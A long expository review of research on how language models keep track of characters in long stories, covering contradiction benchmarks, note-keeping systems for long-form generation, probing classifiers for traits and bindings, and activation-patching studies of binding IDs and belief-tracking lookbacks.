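GPT-5 and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. To account for length, a second measure divides each story's word count by one plus its number of errors, then ranks the models on each prompt. Oddly, this gives an 8,000-word story with one contradiction the same score as a flawless 4,000-word story.

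The low numbers for characterisation are limited evidence for coherent internal models of characters, because they don't measure how often characters act against their traits. The category covers what characters remember, what they know and what they can do. A change in a character's eye colour or name counts as a factual detail, though it is also a failure to keep track of that character's attributes. A reaction that doesn't fit an established personality falls under timeline and plot, as a breach of cause and effect, so Mary's cheeseburger would probably go there. One of the paper's examples, a very shy pupil who suddenly boasts to the whole class, appears under narrative style.

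Most of the models made more errors when they started from a bare premise than when they continued a supplied opening. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the error rates were 0.67 from a premise and 0.39 from an opening. A premise leaves more for the model to invent, so perhaps models are worse at tracking details they invented than facts in the prompt. But a supplied opening may just leave fewer decisions to make, and so fewer chances for error.

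### Where the contradictions fall

*Lost in Stories* reports that models' contradictions cluster around the middle of a story, 40% to 60% of the way through. If models contradicted themselves mainly because early facts had become too distant, the contradictions should pile up towards the end. The paper's averages for particular types of error are mostly a little earlier than the middle. For example, when a character's memory conflicts with an earlier fact, the fact appears 22% of the way through on average, and the contradiction 38% of the way through. If the contradiction were equally likely anywhere after the fact, it would come at about 61% on average.

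The distance between the two passages averages 31% of the story's length for errors in geography, 25% for characters' memories and 23% for names, but only 5% for slips between "I" and "she". In a story of 8,000 words, a character contradicts an earlier memory after about 2,000 words on average. That is well within the length of text these models can process at once, so the model failed to use a fact that was still available to attention. The early positions could also result from the checker examining the end of a long story less thoroughly.

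The researchers also examined how uncertain two small Qwen models were while writing the contradictory passages. They measured *entropy*, which is low when one next token is far more likely than the rest and high when many are about equally likely:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of candidate token i. If the next token is Dorian's eye colour and the model assigns 50% each to "blue" and "green", the entropy is 1 bit. If it assigns 90% to "blue" and 10% to "green", the entropy is about 0.47 bits.

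In the 4-billion-parameter model, entropy averaged 1.28 bits in contradictory passages and 1.07 in the stories as a whole, a difference of 19%. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the difference was 12%. *Lost in Stories* infers that a model "does not err unknowingly" and suggests checking the text when entropy is high.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. Contradictions often involve names, numbers and colours, which are hard to predict even when they are right, while much of the rest of a story consists of words that grammar makes almost certain. A test should compare the model's uncertainty when it gets an eye colour wrong with its uncertainty when it repeats one correctly. If the model is uncertain only when it gets the colour wrong, it has probably failed to find or keep the fact. If it is just as uncertain when it gets the colour right, it may have no firm record of Dorian's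 eye colour in either case.

### A written record of the story

One remedy is to have the model take notes. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, built a system that keeps a structured record while a model writes up to 100,000 words. The model first plans an outline, which stays fixed, then writes one chapter at a time and updates the record after each.

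The record has three parts. The first describes each character's current location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions, and physical or emotional condition. Mary's entry might record that she is at her father's shop, has a sprained wrist, wants to borrow money, and doesn't know that Tom has sold the flat. After the next chapter, the model replaces the whole entry. The second part lists past events that could matter later, and the third lists what the story has set up but not yet resolved, such as an unanswered question. The prompt for a new chapter contains the outline and this record but none of the earlier chapters, although the model can search or reread them.

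The effect was difficult to measure because an automatic judge misses more contradictions as a story gets longer. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged complete stories from an earlier version of the system, it flagged an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. The number flagged per word fell by about half from the shortest stories to the longest, which would have made the longest stories look the most consistent.

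Wan and Chen attribute this to the judge being unable to list every contradiction in such a long text. They therefore asked it to report only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words, using all the earlier text as evidence. To check that it could still find distant facts, they planted 120 explicit contradictions, some with about 100,000 words between the conflicting statements. The judge reported all of them. But it also mistook a quarter of the harmless control pairs for the type of contradiction they were designed to resemble, and it often counted one planted contradiction several times.

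They used this method to compare the structured record with a simpler system in which the model rewrites a summary of the story after each chapter. Both systems used the same outlines. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words.

| Model and system | 10,000-word stories | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.17 | 10.92 | 11.46 | 11.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | 6.39 | 8.35 | 8.91 | 7.24 |
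| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.65 | 8.97 | 9.10 | 9.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, record | 6.83 | 7.70 | 7.70 | 7.22 |

The record made no significant difference for Luna at 10,000 words, but at 100,000 words it reduced contradictions by 23% for Luna and 39% for DeepSeek. At this length, it seems to help both models with characters' memories, but only DeepSeek with names. Contradictions in characters' memories fell from 2.09 to 1.05 per 10,000 words for DeepSeek and from 1.35 to 0.84 for Luna. DeepSeek's confusions of names fell from 0.75 to 0.19 per 10,000 words, while Luna's errors in names and appearance hardly changed.

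These rates are much higher than those in *Lost in Stories*, but the two sets of numbers aren't comparable. When the same kinds of error are counted in the same way, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 6.2 when writing a whole story at once, while the older DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.8 in *Lost in Stories* on prompts of the same type. A newer model is unlikely to be nearly eight times worse, so most of the difference probably comes from the judge and its instructions. Comparisons within each study are more trustworthy than any estimate of how many contradictions a model's stories contain.

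### Whether needing notes counts against an internal model

The results at 100,000 words can't show that the models' own tracking of characters fails over long distances, because neither system gives the model the earlier chapters by default. A model with a reliable internal state for each character should gain little from having that state written out, so a benefit from notes would be evidence of such a failure if the model could also read those chapters. But the activations for the earlier chapters are gone when the next one begins, and the notes replace the text from which the model would have built any internal state. Their benefit is therefore weak evidence about what the model can do with the whole story in view.

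For the closest comparison, the models wrote 10,000-word stories in a single pass, with all their own text available to attention. DeepSeek made 9.29 contradictions per 10,000 words this way, slightly more than with a summary and many more than with the record. Luna made 7.96, also more than with either kind of notes. Having the full text available therefore didn't prevent contradictions. But when the models used notes, they also followed a chapter plan, and in a smaller sample DeepSeek produced nearly eight times as many tokens, including its reasoning, with the summary system as in a single pass. Either difference could explain part of the improvement.

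In stories of 20,000 words, the tools for rereading and correcting earlier chapters helped DeepSeek at least as much as the record did. DeepSeek made 8.35 contradictions per 10,000 words with the full system and 9.79 when it kept the record but lost these tools. Without the record it made 9.40, and it searched and reread earlier chapters far more often. Luna hardly ever searched, and it reread much less than DeepSeek, but it still benefited from the system in the longer stories, so the relative usefulness of the record and the tools may differ between models.

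People take notes too, and a novelist who keeps a file of birthdays and eye colours still has an idea of who the characters are. A writer without such a file may forget an eye colour but never let a timid character act boldly. The file doesn't give a model the ability to use it. If Mary's entry says that she is a vegetarian, the model still has to work out what she would do at a barbecue, and after each chapter it has to decide what has changed about her. Both tasks require it to represent something about Mary, at least while it performs them.

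A model's need for a record is thus evidence that it doesn't reliably maintain an internal state, but not that it can't retrieve details when needed or that its success is only surface consistency. A fairer experiment would give a model all the earlier chapters and compare its stories with and without the record. Researchers could also plant a false entry in the record, such as that Mary eats meat when she doesn't in the chapters. If the model then has her order steak, it is following the record over the chapters.

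## Reading character information out of activations

When a model keeps written notes on a story, anyone can read what it has recorded about a character. Without notes, any record it has of the character is in its activations, and researchers need a probe to find it. De Langis and colleagues used probes to detect incoherent stories. Other researchers have used them to look for characters' traits and jobs, and for the contents of containers. But a probe can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with the language model.

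### How a linear probe works

To train a probe for diet, researchers need many stories about vegetarians, steak lovers and people who eat anything. Each story supplies a vector *h*, the activations at one token and layer, and a label *c* for the person's diet. A linear probe has a list of weights *w* and one extra number *b* for each label, and it computes

P(c | h) = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / Σⱼ exp(w_j · h + b_j)

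The product w_c · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, which gives a score for the label. The rest of the formula, called *softmax*, turns the scores for all the labels into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the correct labels more probable, while the language model stays fixed.

In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) labelled 5,088 words and phrases from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as referring to a character, a time, a place, a cause or none of these. They trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the activations of BERT, an older language model, using 70% of the words and phrases, and tested it on the rest. The probe was right 94% of the time. A control probe trained on random numbers instead of BERT's activations was right 47% of the time.

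The comparison makes the probe look better than it is. About 70% of the labels were "none of these", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored about 70%. The random numbers also differed at every occurrence of a word, so nothing in the control probe's input showed that two occurrences of "Bennet" were the same word. Even if BERT's activations showed only which word was which, the real probe could have learned from the training portion that "Bennet" and "he" refer to characters and "now" refers to a time. Even a perfect probe of this kind would only find the words that mention Mr Bennet and wouldn't reveal what he is like.

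### What a probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a better control. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, another early language model. For the *control task*, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, which it kept in every sentence. "Cat" might always have label 37 and "ran" label 10. ELMo can't have encoded these arbitrary labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

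| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A hidden layer lets a probe combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't. Here, adding one raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than twenty points on meaningless labels, so the more powerful probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

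A similar control for characters would assign each name a random diet, so that every Mary, for example, is labelled a vegetarian regardless of her story. A probe that learns these labels can distinguish names. The real stories would then have to pair each name with each diet equally often. Otherwise, the probe could score well from the names alone, even if the language model had recorded nothing from the story.

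### Beakers and chests

Even a selective probe can do well if most of the questions are easy. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether the language models BART and T5 represent facts that change. One set of texts stated the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other came from a text game in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. They trained a linear probe to recover the final state of each beaker or object, including changes that the text only implied.

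The probe got 75.5% of the beakers right with T5 and 75.0% with BART. A program that assumed nothing had changed would have got 62.7% right, and a probe on an untrained network got 64.9%. If T5's probe got every unchanged beaker right, it got only a third of the changed ones right. Kim and Schuster, who designed the box task, attributed the result largely to trivial cases.

The game texts have a similar weakness. The probe on T5 was right about 96.9% of entities, but always guessing an entity's most common final state scored 81.8%. When Li and colleagues probed mentions of one object for the state of another, accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. If a chest's state can be read almost as well from mentions of a key as from mentions of the chest, the result is weak evidence that the model binds each state to its object. The beaker texts gave stronger evidence of binding, since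 almost nothing about a beaker's state could be read from mentions of a different beaker.

Another of their experiments is harder to dismiss, because assuming that nothing has changed couldn't produce its result. They took two texts that began identically, but one ended with the first beaker being emptied and the other with the second being emptied. They then copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the run where it was emptied into the other run, which should make the model treat both beakers as empty. The share of T5's next instructions that made sense with both beakers empty rose from 37.9% to 75.4%, and BART's from 20.4% to 57.7%.

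However, the encoders of BART and T5 process text in both directions, so the activations at a beaker's first description can reflect later instructions, which isn't possible in a left-to-right model. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) also found that tests based on models' predictions gave different results from the early probing work, which suggests that the models either didn't capture the state or didn't use it. Researchers have since trained probes for the changing contents of boxes, as in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, which a later section covers.

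### A map of personality traits

Personality is hard to label because people disagree about what someone is like. They agree much more about which traits go together, for example that a kind person is probably also forgiving and less likely to be cruel. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compared this shared pattern with the activations of one model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

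The human data came from an online quiz in which about 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Geng and colleagues kept 385 scales, including warm to cold, forgiving to vengeful and diligent to lazy. They correlated every pair of scales across 2,000 characters, so two scales count as close if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other.

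For the model, they used prompts such as "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning", followed by a situation in which people at the two ends of the scale would act differently. They averaged the activations over many responses for each end and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction for the scale. The correlations between these directions form the model's map of traits.

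The human and model maps had a correlation of 0.765 across all 73,920 pairs of scales, and 0.708 after the researchers removed comparisons between near-synonyms. Two dimensions accounted for 59% of the variation in the model's directions. One runs from ignorant and vague to knowledgeable and precise, and the other from cold to warm. In 1968, psychologists had found the same two dimensions in people's impressions of one another.

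Part of the match may come from the method. The researchers used the human ratings to choose which characters the model would play, so a character whom people rate as both kind and forgiving could help define both directions. On 220 scales where they could also build directions without naming any character, the correlation was 0.775 with names and a still substantial 0.635 without them, so the model seems to have learned much of this pattern from text.

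But the map doesn't show that the model represents any one person, because it only describes how traits such as warmth and forgiveness relate in general. It could help a model infer, for example, that a warm person will probably forgive a late guest, but it could also make characters too typical. If a novel presents Mary as kind to everyone but unable to forgive her father, a model that relied on the map would have her forgive him anyway.

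Geng and colleagues profiled the personalities of 256 individual characters, none of whom they had used to build the trait directions. They ran the model on each character's lines from Wikiquote and compared the activations with the direction for each trait. The median correlation between these profiles and human ratings was 0.328 on all the scales and 0.403 on the half of the scales where the two maps agreed best. For Michael Corleone from *The Godfather*, the correlation was 0.77.

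The quoted lines contained almost no explicit trait words, so the match isn't simple word association. But the model may have recognised famous quotations, and the section on novels described how much models depend on knowing who is speaking. In addition, the permutation test for this result shuffled the traits, not the characters, so it can't separate agreement specific to Michael Corleone from agreement that would appear with an average character's ratings. A fairer test would also compare each profile with other characters' ratings.

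The method profiled Little John as cold and selfish based on his blunt lines, though people rate him as a warm companion. Geng and colleagues conclude that the method picks up how a character talks, which can differ from what the character is like. A reader who knows Little John also considers what he does. The quotations came from one character at a time, so the test didn't require the model to keep two characters' traits apart.

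### Who has which attribute

One way to keep characters apart is to design a program that stores a separate record for each one. Holgate and Erk (2021), in *“Politeness, you simpleton!” retorted [MASK]*, gave every major character in 62 classic novels a vector of 300 numbers, which their system updated as it went through the book. They hid the names in each sentence, and the system had to decide whether a hidden name belonged to a given character or to someone else in the same novel. It was right 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and the vectors also contained considerable information about characters' traits. An ordinary language model has no such records built in, so if it binds traits to people, it must have learned to do so.

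Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, developed a method for reading whole facts, such as "Alice lives in Laos", out of a 13-billion-parameter model. It works in two steps. Simple probes first find the names, countries, jobs and foods in the activations at each token. The method then has to work out that Laos goes with Alice and Peru with Bob. It relies on an earlier finding that the activations at a name or an attribute are roughly the sum of two parts:

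activations = content + binding

The content part for "Laos" represents the country, and the binding part resembles that of "Alice" but not that of "Bob". The method matches each attribute to the name with the most similar binding part.

To find the part of the activations that binds names to countries, Feng and colleagues adjusted the activations until the model could only guess whether Alice lived in Laos or Peru. They then looked for pairs of small changes, one at the name and one at the country, that restored the right answer. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to carry the binding information. When they swapped two people's activations in these dimensions, the model swapped the people's countries. This is strong evidence that the model uses the binding information, since the text still had the same names and countries.

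The researchers trained the probes on simple sentences about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. They then tested them on new, similar sentences, on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of the stories. The table shows how often the probes got all six facts right, and how often the model did when asked directly. The last two columns give the results after they added the instruction "Always answer the opposite" to the text.

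| Text | Probes | Asking the model | Probes, with instruction | Asking, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 97% | 100% | 98% | 7% |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 55% | 4% |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 24% | 6% |

The 55% figure for short stories understates how many facts the probes got right, because one wrong fact in six counts as a failure. The overlap between the probes' facts and the true ones averaged 0.90, where 1 would be perfect. When the researchers matched names and attributes using 50 random dimensions instead of the binding dimensions, the probes never got all six facts right, so finding the right words in the activations wasn't enough to recover the facts.

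The instruction changed the model's answers but hardly affected the probes, so the activations can contain the right facts about a person when the output doesn't, as also happens when a model writes a lying character. The experiment on gender stereotypes is more relevant to ordinary errors. The text stated the sex of two people with stereotypically male or female jobs. The model's answers leaned towards the stereotype, and the probes did too, though less, so some of the bias seems to affect the binding itself, much as in Harding's invented example of a model that represents a doctor as male.

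The method has worked only in a narrow range of cases so far. With three people in the text, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third. The facts were stated explicitly, never changed and came from short lists of possible values. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the approach as a way to move from reading concepts to reading propositions. For Mary, that would mean reading the proposition that she eats no meat from a story that never says so and has more than two people in it.

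### Eight characters in one prompt

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied implied traits and larger casts. Each of their 10,000 prompts described eight characters in turn, in four sentences each. The sentences implied one of 15 traits, such as patient, brave, honest or organised. For example, George collects smooth stones from riverbeds, and people gravitate towards him during storms. The researchers recorded the activations at the full stop of each sentence, in a middle layer of Qwen3-32B.

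They wanted to know whether the activations at one token contain the traits of several characters at once. An ordinary probe isn't well suited to this, because the model may represent "this character is brave" differently from "the last character was brave". Their *multi-slot probe* therefore contains several linear classifiers, called slots, and learns which slot to use for which character at each token. If *h* is the vector of activations at token *t*, the calculation for character *e* has three steps:

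α(e,t) = softmax(R_e · h)

z(k,t) = W_k · h

p(e,t) = softmax(Σₖ α(e,t,k) · z(k,t))

The probe first calculates how much to rely on each slot, using a set of weights *R* specific to the character's place in the list. Each slot *k* then scores each of the 15 traits with its own weights *W*. Finally, the probe adds up the slots' scores in those proportions and turns them into probabilities. The probe is trained only to predict the right trait for every character described so far, without any specification of what each slot is for.

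With one slot, the probe was right 29.7% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 47.0% with two slots and 56.3% with four. One slot specialised in the character that the current sentence describes, and the probe identified that character's trait almost perfectly. Another specialised in the character just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the *current-entity* and *prior-entity* slots. Traits of characters further back were much harder to read, except for those of the first character in the list.

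The two slots read different directions in the activations. Their weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so the direction for "the current character is brave" is almost unrelated to the direction for "the previous character was brave". Bogdan and Lindsey also compared the pattern of similarities among traits in the two slots and found a correlation of only 0.34. This makes it less likely that a model has a single map of traits that it applies to every character, though the comparison covers just 15 traits in a different model from the one Geng and colleagues used.

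Each prompt appeared in only the training set or the test set, but the descriptions came from a shared pool. The same description could therefore appear in both sets, and the probe's accuracy may partly reflect descriptions it was trained on. The arrangement of slots looks more secure, because separate classifiers for every token and character showed the same pattern of accuracy, and multiple slots also helped on a Llama model. The two slots appeared again in conversations where the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. When the assistant described itself, the probe found its traits in the same way as anyone else's.

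### What the model does with the slots

Even if a probe can read Alice's trait at the words about Bob, the model may not use that information there. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with simpler lists in which, for example, Zed is strong, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, Carol is funny, David is brave and Elaine is organised. In the first test, they asked the model who came after Alice.

The researchers swapped Alice and Carol in a second list, which changed the right answer from Bob to David. They then copied the activations for only Bob's and David's sentences from the second list into the run on the first. Those sentences have the same words in both lists but follow a different person in each. This shifted the model's answer away from Bob and towards David, so the model does use the prior-entity information to work out order.

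In the second test, the model had to say whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. In the original list, none did. Bogdan and Lindsey averaged activations from 1,000 other lists to find the direction for each trait of a previous character. At the word "cool" in Bob's sentence, they subtracted the direction for "the previous character is tall" and added the one for "the previous character is uncool". This made the model more likely to report opposite traits, and the reverse change made it less likely to. The effect appeared only when they changed the input to the step in each layer that processes each vector separately. The model therefore seems to combine the two characters' traits at Bob's tokens.

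In the other two tests, the model answered a question about a single person, either whether the list included anyone tall or what the tall character's name was. Replacing the activations in Alice's own sentence changed the model's answers, but replacing those in the next character's sentence had virtually no effect, even though a probe can read Alice's trait there. Steering the prior-entity slot also made no difference when the model had to recite the whole list.

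In Harding's terms, the prior-entity slot contains information about Alice's height that the model uses to compare neighbours but not to recall who is tall. A probe alone would not have revealed this difference. To answer a question about Alice, the model seems to retrieve the information from the sentence that describes her, which fits retrieval on demand. But these lists never mention Alice again after that sentence. A story would mention her again in later scenes, and the model could store her traits at those mentions, so the tests don't show whether it maintains a state for a character who keeps reappearing.

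### Two people on one word

Retrieving facts from a person's own sentence works less well when one word applies to two people. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The models had to complete a statement about who prepares or consumes what. Because "food" comes after both names, a model that reads from left to right may have to bind it to both Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming at that one token.

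Guessing would be right half the time, and a model that kept only one of the two bindings could reach 75%. Qwen3-32B barely did better than guessing. Much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, also regularly made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistently correct. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name has its own token after the food, so the vocabulary and the facts weren't the problem.

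It isn't clear how the stronger models manage it. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the models might combine "Alice" and "prepares" into a single vector, keep a separate slot for each person, or store one of the bindings at the next token, but they didn't test these possibilities. A model that writes out its reasoning may avoid the difficulty by splitting the sentence in two. But a model that reads "Mary refuses and Joan orders the steak" in the middle of a novel usually has no occasion to do that, and if it confuses the two bindings, it could treat Mary as the one who eats meat for the rest of the book.

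## Changing activations to find what the model uses

The experiments by Bogdan and Lindsey showed that a probe can find information the model doesn't use to answer a question. To learn what a model uses, researchers have to change the activations. The most informative experiments begin with an exact prediction of what the change will do.

### Predicting the result of a swap

An *interchange intervention* is activation patching used to test an explicit hypothesis. Researchers write down a *causal model*, a short list of steps by which the language model might get from the text to the answer. They then run the language model on an original text and a counterfactual one, copy some activations from the counterfactual run into the original run, and compare the new answer with the one the causal model predicts.

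Suppose the activations at the second mention of Mary's name store the fact that she is vegetarian. Replacing them with the activations from a story in which she loves steak should then make her order steak, without changing her friend's order. If she still orders salad, the model either stores her diet elsewhere or doesn't store it at all.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, measure the agreement by *interchange intervention accuracy*:

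accuracy = number of pairs where the output after the swap matches the prediction ÷ number of pairs

A score of 1 doesn't prove that the causal model is right, since a different list of steps might predict the same outputs for the same pairs of texts. Researchers therefore need to use pairs for which rival hypotheses predict different outputs.

### Binding IDs

Much of the work on binding goes back to Feng and Steinhardt's *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). They gave the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked it which city Bob lives in.

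Feng and Steinhardt hypothesized that the model attaches one abstract mark, a *binding ID*, to both "Alice" and "France", and a different one to both "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer the question about Bob, it finds the country with the same mark. If this is right, replacing the activations at "France" with those at the first country in another text should make the model answer that Alice lives in the new country and Bob still lives in Thailand. The model's answers changed as predicted. Feng and Steinhardt also altered the position information in the calculation as if the two names' activations had traded places. The answers hardly changed, so the activations appear to carry the mark regardless of their position in the sentence.

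They then tested whether the model simply adds the mark to the content, as the propositional probes later assumed. If so, averaging the difference between the activations at second and first countries cancels out the content and leaves only the difference between the two marks. Adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's should swap the marks. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answers.

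| Change | Questions about Alice | Questions about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' marks | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' marks | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Swap both, using random vectors of the same size | 97% | 100% |

The effects of swapping both sets of marks should cancel out, and they did. The marks also work across topics. In texts with three people, the model answered 88% of questions correctly when Feng and Steinhardt replaced the marks with vectors estimated from texts of the same kind. It answered 71% correctly with vectors from texts about coloured shapes, but only 31% with random vectors. The model thus seems to link Alice to France in much the same way as it links a square to green. But Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

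Adding an average difference can also produce activations that the model would never compute by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this with several common methods, including the one Feng and Steinhardt used, even when the model gave the predicted answers. An edited model might therefore reach those answers through computations it doesn't normally use. The random vectors show that a disturbance of the same size isn't enough to change the answers, but they don't rule out that possibility. This is less of a concern for the experiment that replaced the activations at "France", because the model had computed the replacements itself, though for another text.

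### Finding one person among twenty

With two people, a mark could mean little more than "first" or "second". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested whether position is enough in longer lists. In a short version of the test, the original text has Ann loving ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the counterfactual text, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the counterfactual text into the run on the original. The new answer depends on what those activations contain.

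| Content of the copied activations | Name of the mechanism | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| "The second pair" | Positional | jam |
| "The pair with Ann in it" | Lexical | ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | Reflexive | pie |
| Nothing relevant | None | tea |

The model could also answer "pie" because the copied activations already contain the finished answer. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made Ann love cod in the counterfactual text, since cod doesn't occur in the original. Copying activations from the same layer no longer produced the counterfactual answer, but copying from the next layer produced "cod". So the activations at the earlier layer held a pointer rather than the answer itself, and the pointer had nothing to point to in the original text.

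The full experiment used lists of twenty groups. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right position. The model compensated with the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, in proportions that depended on word order. For example, answering "Who loves tea?" requires a pointer because "Tim" comes before "tea" and attention only reaches backwards, so the activations at "Tim" can't contain anything about his drink.

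A simple formula for the score of each group *i* reproduced the model's answers well:

score(i) = w₁ · N(i; i_pos, σ) + w₂ · [i = i_lex] + w₃ · [i = i_ref]

N is a bell curve centred on the group that the positional mechanism indicates, and it is widest for groups in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 for the group that the lexical or reflexive mechanism indicates and 0 for all others. The weights *w* set how much each mechanism counts. The formula's similarity to the language model's probabilities averaged 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone averaged 0.44, worse than treating all groups as equally likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw similar patterns in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

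They also put filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker and the positional one less precise, especially in the first half of the list. This is a problem for long fiction, because a model tracking a large cast most needs the lexical mechanism, which uses Mary's name to find her diet. If the pattern carries over to stories, a model should tend to confuse Mary with people introduced near her in the text. A model that kept a separate, up-to-date record for each person would be unlikely to make that mistake. But characters in a story usually reappear, unlike the people in these lists, and each appearance gives the model another chance to link them to their attributes.

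Characters also have more than one attribute. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studied how models represent texts that state several relations for each entity over several sentences. It found that the activations form a rough grid, with one direction for the entity and another for the relation, so "Mary" and "eats" would identify one cell. Patching activations within this grid changed the models' answers as predicted. A row of cells for Mary would resemble the record that Karttunen imagined for each individual in a text.

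### Bob, Carla and the drinks

Prakash and colleagues used interchange interventions to study beliefs. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Under the instructions, people have beliefs only about what they did or saw, and the right answer is otherwise "unknown". The model should therefore answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in the cup, and "unknown" when asked what she believes is in the bottle.

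Their causal model uses a type of step they call a *lookback*. The language model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the *address*, sits beside information that may be needed later, and the other, the *pointer*, sits at the token where that information is needed. Attention matches the pointer to the address and copies the information beside the address, the *payload*, to that token. The procedure for the question about Carla's cup is as follows.

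1. The model gives each character, container and drink an *ordering ID*. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
2. At the word "coffee", the model stores the IDs of Carla and the cup as an address, with the ID "second drink" as the payload. When the question names Carla and the cup, copies of their IDs reach the last token as a pointer. This *binding lookback* retrieves "second drink", but not yet the word "coffee".
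3. "Second drink" now becomes a pointer itself. It leads back to the word "coffee", and this *answer lookback* retrieves the word.

If this is right, the last token should hold "second drink" but not "coffee" at some layers. To find these layers, Prakash and colleagues paired the story with one in which Carla and her cup come first and the cup contains tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". They then copied the last token's activations from the tea story into the run on the coffee story.

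If the copied activations contained the finished answer, the model should say "tea", and if they contained nothing relevant, it should still say "coffee". But if they contained "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which neither run had given. In Llama 3 70B, the answer was consistently "beer" when the researchers copied activations from layers 34 to 52. When they copied from layers after 56, it was "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. Word association is unlikely to explain the "beer" result, because beer doesn't occur in the tea story and is the wrong answer in the coffee story.

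Prakash and colleagues tested the earlier steps in similar ways. In one test, they swapped the ordering IDs at the characters and containers. This changes both the address and the pointer, so they still match, and the model's answer stayed the same, as expected. When the researchers repeated the swap but froze the activations at the drinks, only the pointer could change, and the model gave the other drink. This worked at layers 20 to 34. Swaps at the drinks worked best at layers 33 to 38, so the effects appear in the order that the causal model requires.

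### When a patch works for the wrong reason

Prakash and colleagues made some of their swaps twice, once with the whole vector of activations and once with only a few directions in it. They found those directions by training a filter to select ones that, when swapped, made the model give the predicted answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how such a search can find directions that produce the predicted answer even though the model doesn't normally use them.

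Suppose one direction in the activations differs between two stories but has no effect on the answer, and a second, *dormant* direction could change the answer but has the same value in both stories. Write the activations as (first direction, dormant direction), with (1, 0) for story A and (−1, 0) for story B. A search might settle on the diagonal between the two directions, v = (1, 1)/√2. Along this diagonal, story A has the value 1/√2 and story B has −1/√2. Giving story A the value from story B produces

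(1, 0) − √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1)

The dormant direction is now at −1, a value it didn't have in either story, and the answer changes. A researcher could conclude that the diagonal carries the information the model uses, although the model used neither direction to tell the stories apart.

Copying the whole vector avoids this problem, because story A would become (−1, 0) and its answer would stay the same. The "beer" result also appeared when the researchers copied the whole vector, so it doesn't depend on the learned directions. For the other two models they analysed, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 14B, they copied only whole vectors and found the same procedure. The 50 binding dimensions in the work on propositional probes are more open to the objection, because those researchers chose the dimensions by their effect on the answer.

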